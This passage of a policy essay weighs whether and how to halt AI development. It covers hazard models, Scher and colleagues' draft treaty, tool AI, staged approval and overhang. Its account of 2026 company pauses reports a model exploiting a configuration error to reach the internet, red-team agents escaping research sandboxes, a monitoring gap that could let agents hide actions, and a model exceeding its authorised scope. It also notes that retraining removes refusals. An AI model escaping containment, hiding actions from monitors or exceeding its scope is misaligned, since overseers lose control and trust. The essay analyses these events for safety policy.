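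Suppose every tenfold rise in income adds the same amount to the value of a year of life, so that a year is worth 1 point on an income of $10,000 and 2 points on $100,000. Giving up a tenth of one year's income costs about 0.046 points in either case. On the lower income, someone with forty years to live should make that sacrifice to avoid a 0.11% risk of death, while on the higher income a 0.06% risk is enough to justify it. The richer person would also give up $10,000 instead of $1,000. Bostrom mentions earlier work by the economists Hall and Jones, who found a similar reason for richer societies to spend a larger share of their income on health.

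In a poor society, technology may add danger faster than people are willing to pay to remove it. Once people are richer, their spending on safety can catch up and the danger can fall. Some economists expect pollution to follow the same path, which they call an environmental Kuznets curve. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis. In the version Aschenbrenner published in 2020, however, the risk may rise for several centuries before it falls.

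Faster growth makes long-term survival more likely in the simplest version of the model, because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose a dangerous stage has a hazard of 0.5% a year and takes forty years to pass through. The total risk is 18%, or 9.5% if society moves twice as fast. Freezing all technology for ten years during that stage would raise the risk to 22%. Halting AI alone would probably add less, since other technologies and the economy could keep advancing.

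Risk falls only if safety spending is effective. In the 2020 version, the hazard is proportional to C^ε × H^(−β), where C is what society produces for consumption and H is what it produces for safety. If ε is 1 and β is 0.5, doubling consumption doubles the hazard, and society has to produce four times as much safety to cancel the increase. If safety is much less effective than that, the hazard may never fall.

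Governments also have to spend enough on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a planner chooses the best policy for society, even if the planner cares little about the distant future. Thorstad objects that real governments would spend too little because each country's spending benefits the whole world. A country with 4% of the world's people would pay the full cost of its own safety programme but receive only about 4% of the benefit.

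Growth can do harm if policy does not respond to it. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, technology grows as (1 + t)^k, with t in years, while steadily improving policy divides the hazard by (1 + t)². Humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely if k is below 1, but none if technology grows faster, with k above 1.

Thorstad also objected that the 2020 version treated consumption as the source of the danger, although engineered pathogens and misaligned AI come from advances in technology. The newer version avoids this problem by linking the hazard directly to technology. His concern that safety research can also create danger still applies. For example, a system that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

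The argument for speed changes when the danger comes from making new discoveries rather than from living with old ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this transition risk as a hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If society makes a given advance twice as fast and nothing else changes, the accumulated hazard falls by 29% when ζ is 0.5, stays the same when ζ is 1, and doubles when ζ is 2. They conclude that the overall effect of speed is ambiguous, partly because people who expect to be richer may spend more on safety.

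For superintelligence, ζ is probably above 1, because researchers need time to study each system before they build the next. The model therefore gives some reason to hope for safety without superintelligence, but no general reason to hurry towards superintelligence.

### Other ways to reduce the danger

Other measures could start without waiting for wealth to accumulate. Physical defences such as clean indoor air can protect people even if nobody becomes wiser. But each defence works against only some threats, and Bostrom acknowledges that some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, may have no adequate defence.

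Governments can also restrict dangerous technologies. Bostrom partly credits treaties and other non-proliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons. For biology, he suggests background checks in some laboratories, licences for amateurs, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting people buy their own synthesis machines. He calls this partial protection. It would work best against dangers already recognised.

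Better institutions could make such restrictions last. Some governments have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, and citizens' assemblies can do something similar. Thorstad doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are, so these reforms probably won't reduce the danger a thousandfold. A much smaller reduction would still be useful during a ten-year halt. If defences, restrictions and institutions together halved a hazard of 0.5% a year, the ten-year risk would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%.

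More specialised AI might help too. Carlsmith discusses Aguirre's proposal to build "tool AI" instead of AI that is general, autonomous and highly capable all at once. Aguirre hopes such tools could provide many of the same benefits, but Carlsmith suspects people would have to give up more than Aguirre suggests. A coalition could allow a system that only designed vaccines, but it would have to make sure nobody could use the system to design pathogens.

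No one has shown that any of these measures can bring the yearly danger close to zero and keep it there. The same is true of superintelligence, which does not exist. The claim that only superintelligence could do this goes well beyond the evidence.

### The quickest route may not be the safest

Superintelligence is more plausibly the quickest way to end the danger than the only way. Institutions can take decades to reform, and the risk on Aschenbrenner's curve may take centuries to start falling. A safe superintelligence might produce strong defences within a few years, but people would first have to survive building it.

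Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by about 10% a year while researchers work on it. Suppose also that the background hazard starts at 0.5% a year and that an aligned superintelligence would remove all later danger. The table shows humanity's chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, depending on how quickly other measures reduce the background hazard.

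| Without superintelligence, the hazard | Build it now | Wait ten years, then build it | Never build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 20 years | 80% | 89% | 87% |
| Halves every 50 years | 80% | 88% | 70% |
| Never falls | 80% | 88% | 0% |

If the hazard halves every twenty years, never building superintelligence is safer than building it now, even though building it would end the danger sooner. If the hazard never falls, superintelligence is necessary for long-term survival, but waiting ten years is still better than building it immediately. The need for superintelligence is therefore a much stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a ten-year halt. A lower transition risk would make a greater difference. If it started at 5%, building superintelligence now would give the best chance of survival in every row.

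## How the level and form of a delay change the danger

A ten-year delay at the AI level of 2024 would be less dangerous than one at the level of 2028. The danger also depends on what a coalition restricts, since a rule about training new models doesn't restrict the models people already have.

### Where to stop

A coalition could stop AI development before dangerous biological and cyber abilities are widespread, at the present level, or just short of superintelligence. The later it stops development, the more models can do for both attackers and defenders.

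The table extends the earlier invented example, in which today's AI adds a risk of 0.3% a year and AI just short of superintelligence adds 1.2%. It assumes that better models also speed up defensive work.

| Where AI stops | Risk in the first year | Share of remaining risk that defenders remove each year | Ten-year risk without defensive work | Ten-year risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before dangerous abilities spread | 0.1% | A tenth | 1.0% | 0.6% |
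| At the present level | 0.3% | A fifth | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Just short of superintelligence | 1.2% | Half | 11.4% | 2.4% |

Defenders would have to remove about 90% of the remaining risk every year to make the late stop as safe as a stop at the present level. Half of the late stop's 2.4% risk falls in the first year, before most of the defensive work is done. Giving defenders the models well before anyone else would therefore help a lot.

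A late stop would give safety researchers better systems to study, which is the point of Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is also the hardest kind of stop to carry out. Scher and colleagues write that nobody has reliable methods for predicting when AI will develop dangerous abilities. AISI did not foresee how soon a model would break into its Zero Energy network. A coalition that planned to stop one model before the dangerous one could easily build the dangerous one before realizing it.

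### What nobody can withhold any more

The earliest stop is no longer fully possible. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had published the weights of many of them. No treaty can realistically prevent people from using those published models. The cyber skills of open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 are now permanently available, as is any help that published models give with virology.

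The ability to carry out long attacks on well-defended networks may be different, because a few months' difference in when a halt begins could determine whether it stays private for years or becomes permanently public. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models trail by the four to seven months that AISI measured, one with Astra's cyber skills would appear between January and April 2027, though it could take longer.

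Even a halt signed in January would have to stop companies that are behind from catching up. The hypothetical coalition allows any company to train a model as good as the best existing one, so one of them could still reach Astra's level in the spring and publish the weights.

### Limits on training, release and use

A limit on training keeps new abilities from appearing. A limit on release keeps a model's weights with a developer that can monitor or withdraw it, and a limit on use restricts what customers may do with a model the developer runs for them. Halting training leaves the present danger of misuse roughly unchanged, so a coalition worried about the danger during the delay also needs limits on release and use.

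ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* describes how OpenAI's Daybreak programme limits use through two tiers of access. A wide group of organisations gets general models for work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, while a more restricted tier offers specialised models for finding and confirming software flaws. A security architect quoted in the article thinks the wider tier fixes the problem Hugging Face had in July, when its staff could not get help from the leading models.

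OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", which is similar to Toner's adaptation buffer. A halt on training could prolong this window, but strict limits on use could waste it if they also denied defenders access.

Limits on using AI are harder to enforce than limits on training it. Scher and colleagues write that inspectors can check much more easily whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work, and this is one of their main reasons for stopping early. Once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, or can do much of the work of AI research, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which takes more intrusive inspections.

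In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously able to advance AI research much. OpenAI has since rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, and Amodei says AI systems are helping to build their successors. A treaty signed in January 2027 would therefore probably need controls on how models are used that a 2025 treaty could have omitted.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed its work twice in 2026. In early August, it stopped any activity involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it announced a broader slowdown, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it was moving resources to safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave the Hugging Face attack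 and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons. Axios reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet.

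The exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool used in popular web software (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Brotli's maintainers then released updated versions, so OpenAI's work around the pause made other companies safer. Finding the flaw took capable models, which is a reason to let defenders keep using them during a longer halt.

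OpenAI resumed training in environments without internet access, as it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported in October that the two organisations had not verified this.

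Anthropic took similar steps on a smaller scale. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

These pauses affected work inside the companies but did not delay public releases for long. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

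The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all progress, the cyber tasks that models could handle would have ended up only about 11% shorter than otherwise, based on AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. A pause of that length can give a company time to repair its own security, but it gives hospitals and power companies hardly any extra time to replace old equipment.

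### The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues propose a far stricter halt, which could last for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. The draft regulates training by the amount of computation it uses.

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
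| More than 10^24 | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |
| More than 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

The upper limit is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in 2025. A company behind the leaders therefore could not catch up just by training its own models, although it could under the imaginary coalition's rule. The gap between private and public models would close much more slowly unless someone stole or published the leading models.

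Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips at a declared site. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the upper limit. Inspectors there could use cameras and power readings, and could limit the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

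These limits would not hold for long without restrictions on research. If training methods became three times more efficient each year, then after ten years sixteen H100s could match in about 18 minutes a training run that takes 10^24 operations today. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient general-purpose training, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

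Under the draft, existing models could keep running at monitored sites, and small groups of chips would need no monitoring. Someone with a published model could retrain it for a week on sixteen H100s without permission, which is probably enough to remove its refusals. The draft would therefore do much more to stop new dangerous abilities than to control existing ones.

The draft would leave defenders with the models they already had and any new specialised ones. It encourages research in fields such as drug discovery and allows exceptions for large medical models, which could speed up work on vaccines.

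Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt only once alignment research had a record of success over several years and strong controls on misuse were in place. This is in tension with Binder's rule, under which a dangerous interim is a reason to build superintelligence sooner. Under Scher and colleagues' conditions, poor control of misuse would be a reason to keep waiting, which would expose the world to the misuse of existing models for longer. Waiting makes sense if a more advanced AI would give attackers better tools, but not if it would reliably stop them.

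### Capable tools without general agents

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for "tool AI", which may be general, autonomous or highly capable, but not all three at once. A program that designed proteins could be extremely capable, and a general assistant could answer questions on any subject, as long as it did not carry out long projects by itself.

The proposal would most reduce the danger from uncontrolled agents. The attack on Hugging Face needed systems that could work for days without human direction. The proposal would reduce the danger of biological misuse less, because a trained biologist with bad intentions might want the specialised protein tool it permits and would not need that tool to act on its own. Defenders could keep many of their best tools, but a human who has to approve every step may be too slow against an automated attack.

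The line would also be hard to enforce once a capable general model had spread. A programmer can turn an assistant into an agent by writing software that feeds the model's answers back to it and lets it use a computer. Aguirre discusses controls built into chips, including limits on speed and on how much a chip may do before it needs new permission. These controls could limit what a rented model does, but they would not affect a published model running on an older chip.

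Carlsmith thinks tool AI works better as a stage on the way to safe superintelligence than as a permanent arrangement.

### Approval in stages

Carlsmith prefers staged approval to a single long pause, and he describes how it could work within one country. A company would give a regulator that builds no AI a safety case, which is a documented argument that the company's next model will be safe. He compares this to how aviation authorities certify aircraft made by competing companies.

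Such a regulator could also require defenders to be ready before a new ability appears. Suppose each new step doubles the annual risk from 0.3% to 0.6%, and the regulator allows the next step only after defenders, who remove a fifth of the risk each year, have brought it back to 0.3%. Each step then takes about three years. The risk over ten years is about 4%, compared with 1.3% if AI stays at the present level and defenders work at the same speed. But the coalition that kept AI at the present level would still have to go through the same steps later, and its researchers would have spent the decade studying older systems.

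Staged approval is much harder between rival countries because the process itself could spread dangerous methods. To judge an American company's safety case, an international body might need to see the company's most valuable secrets, and some of the body's staff might pass them to a secret project in China. Carlsmith sees few good ways around this. The countries could share their methods openly, which the leader would resist, or refuse all further development. Better tools might one day let inspectors check a safety case without seeing the secrets. He also thinks the standards for approval may have to change if unapproved projects are catching up, since holding back the careful developers would then achieve less.

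### Overhang

A halt can build up an overhang, a stock of unused hardware and methods that allows a sudden jump in capability when the halt ends. If chips and methods keep improving during the halt, the first company allowed to train a large model can use all of those improvements at once. Carlsmith worries that this could harm a society that had not adapted to the accumulated progress.

The next table roughly estimates the jump after ten years, assuming that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years and that methods improve threefold a year. In normal times, training runs also grow four- to fivefold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Together, growth in computation and better methods come to about 13.5-fold a year.

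| What keeps improving during the halt | Increase available when it ends | Equivalent in normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 1.9 million-fold | 5.6 years |
| Methods only | 59,000-fold | 4.2 years |
| Chips only | 32-fold | 1.3 years |

AI would still be less advanced after a ten-year halt than after ten years of normal progress. The danger is that several years of progress could arrive within months once the halt ended, leaving defenders little time to prepare for each new ability. Companies that had stockpiled chips could make the jump even larger.

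The draft agreement reduces the overhang by restricting research and letting the coalition cap the number of AI chips made each year. A regulator could also raise the training limit in small steps instead of removing it. If the limit rose tenfold each year, even the 59,000-fold improvement would take nearly five years to use up.

Gradual release works only if the halt ends as planned. If a government withdraws and immediately starts training, the size of the jump depends on how many chips it has and what its researchers know. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could break out quickly if existing chips were left in place, but might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry if the coalition had dismantled it. They still prefer to keep the chips, because destroying them would also end the useful services that run on them. Those services include the models that defenders need.

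### The price of strict enforcement

Closing these gaps takes power over chips, researchers and eventually the everyday use of AI. Under the draft, two governments would control the coalition, and countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips from its members. Enforcement could also lead to war. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident nobody anywhere was secretly researching algorithms would require surveillance that is "extremely scary in itself". He also fears that international restraint could push AI development into a single project, or depend on one country with overwhelming military power.

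Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their agreement, but think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument is strong if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon, but weaker for the later years of a long halt, when the inspectors and their files would have been in place for a decade. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and setting a date for their powers to expire.

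Even a 1% chance that strict enforcement would produce a permanent tyranny over ten years would add about 0.1% a year to existential risk, as much as Carlsmith allows for all the background dangers together. A coalition could avoid some of this risk by stopping early, because it could accept looser enforcement. If it waited until AI could do its own research, it would need to monitor far more of what people did with their computers.
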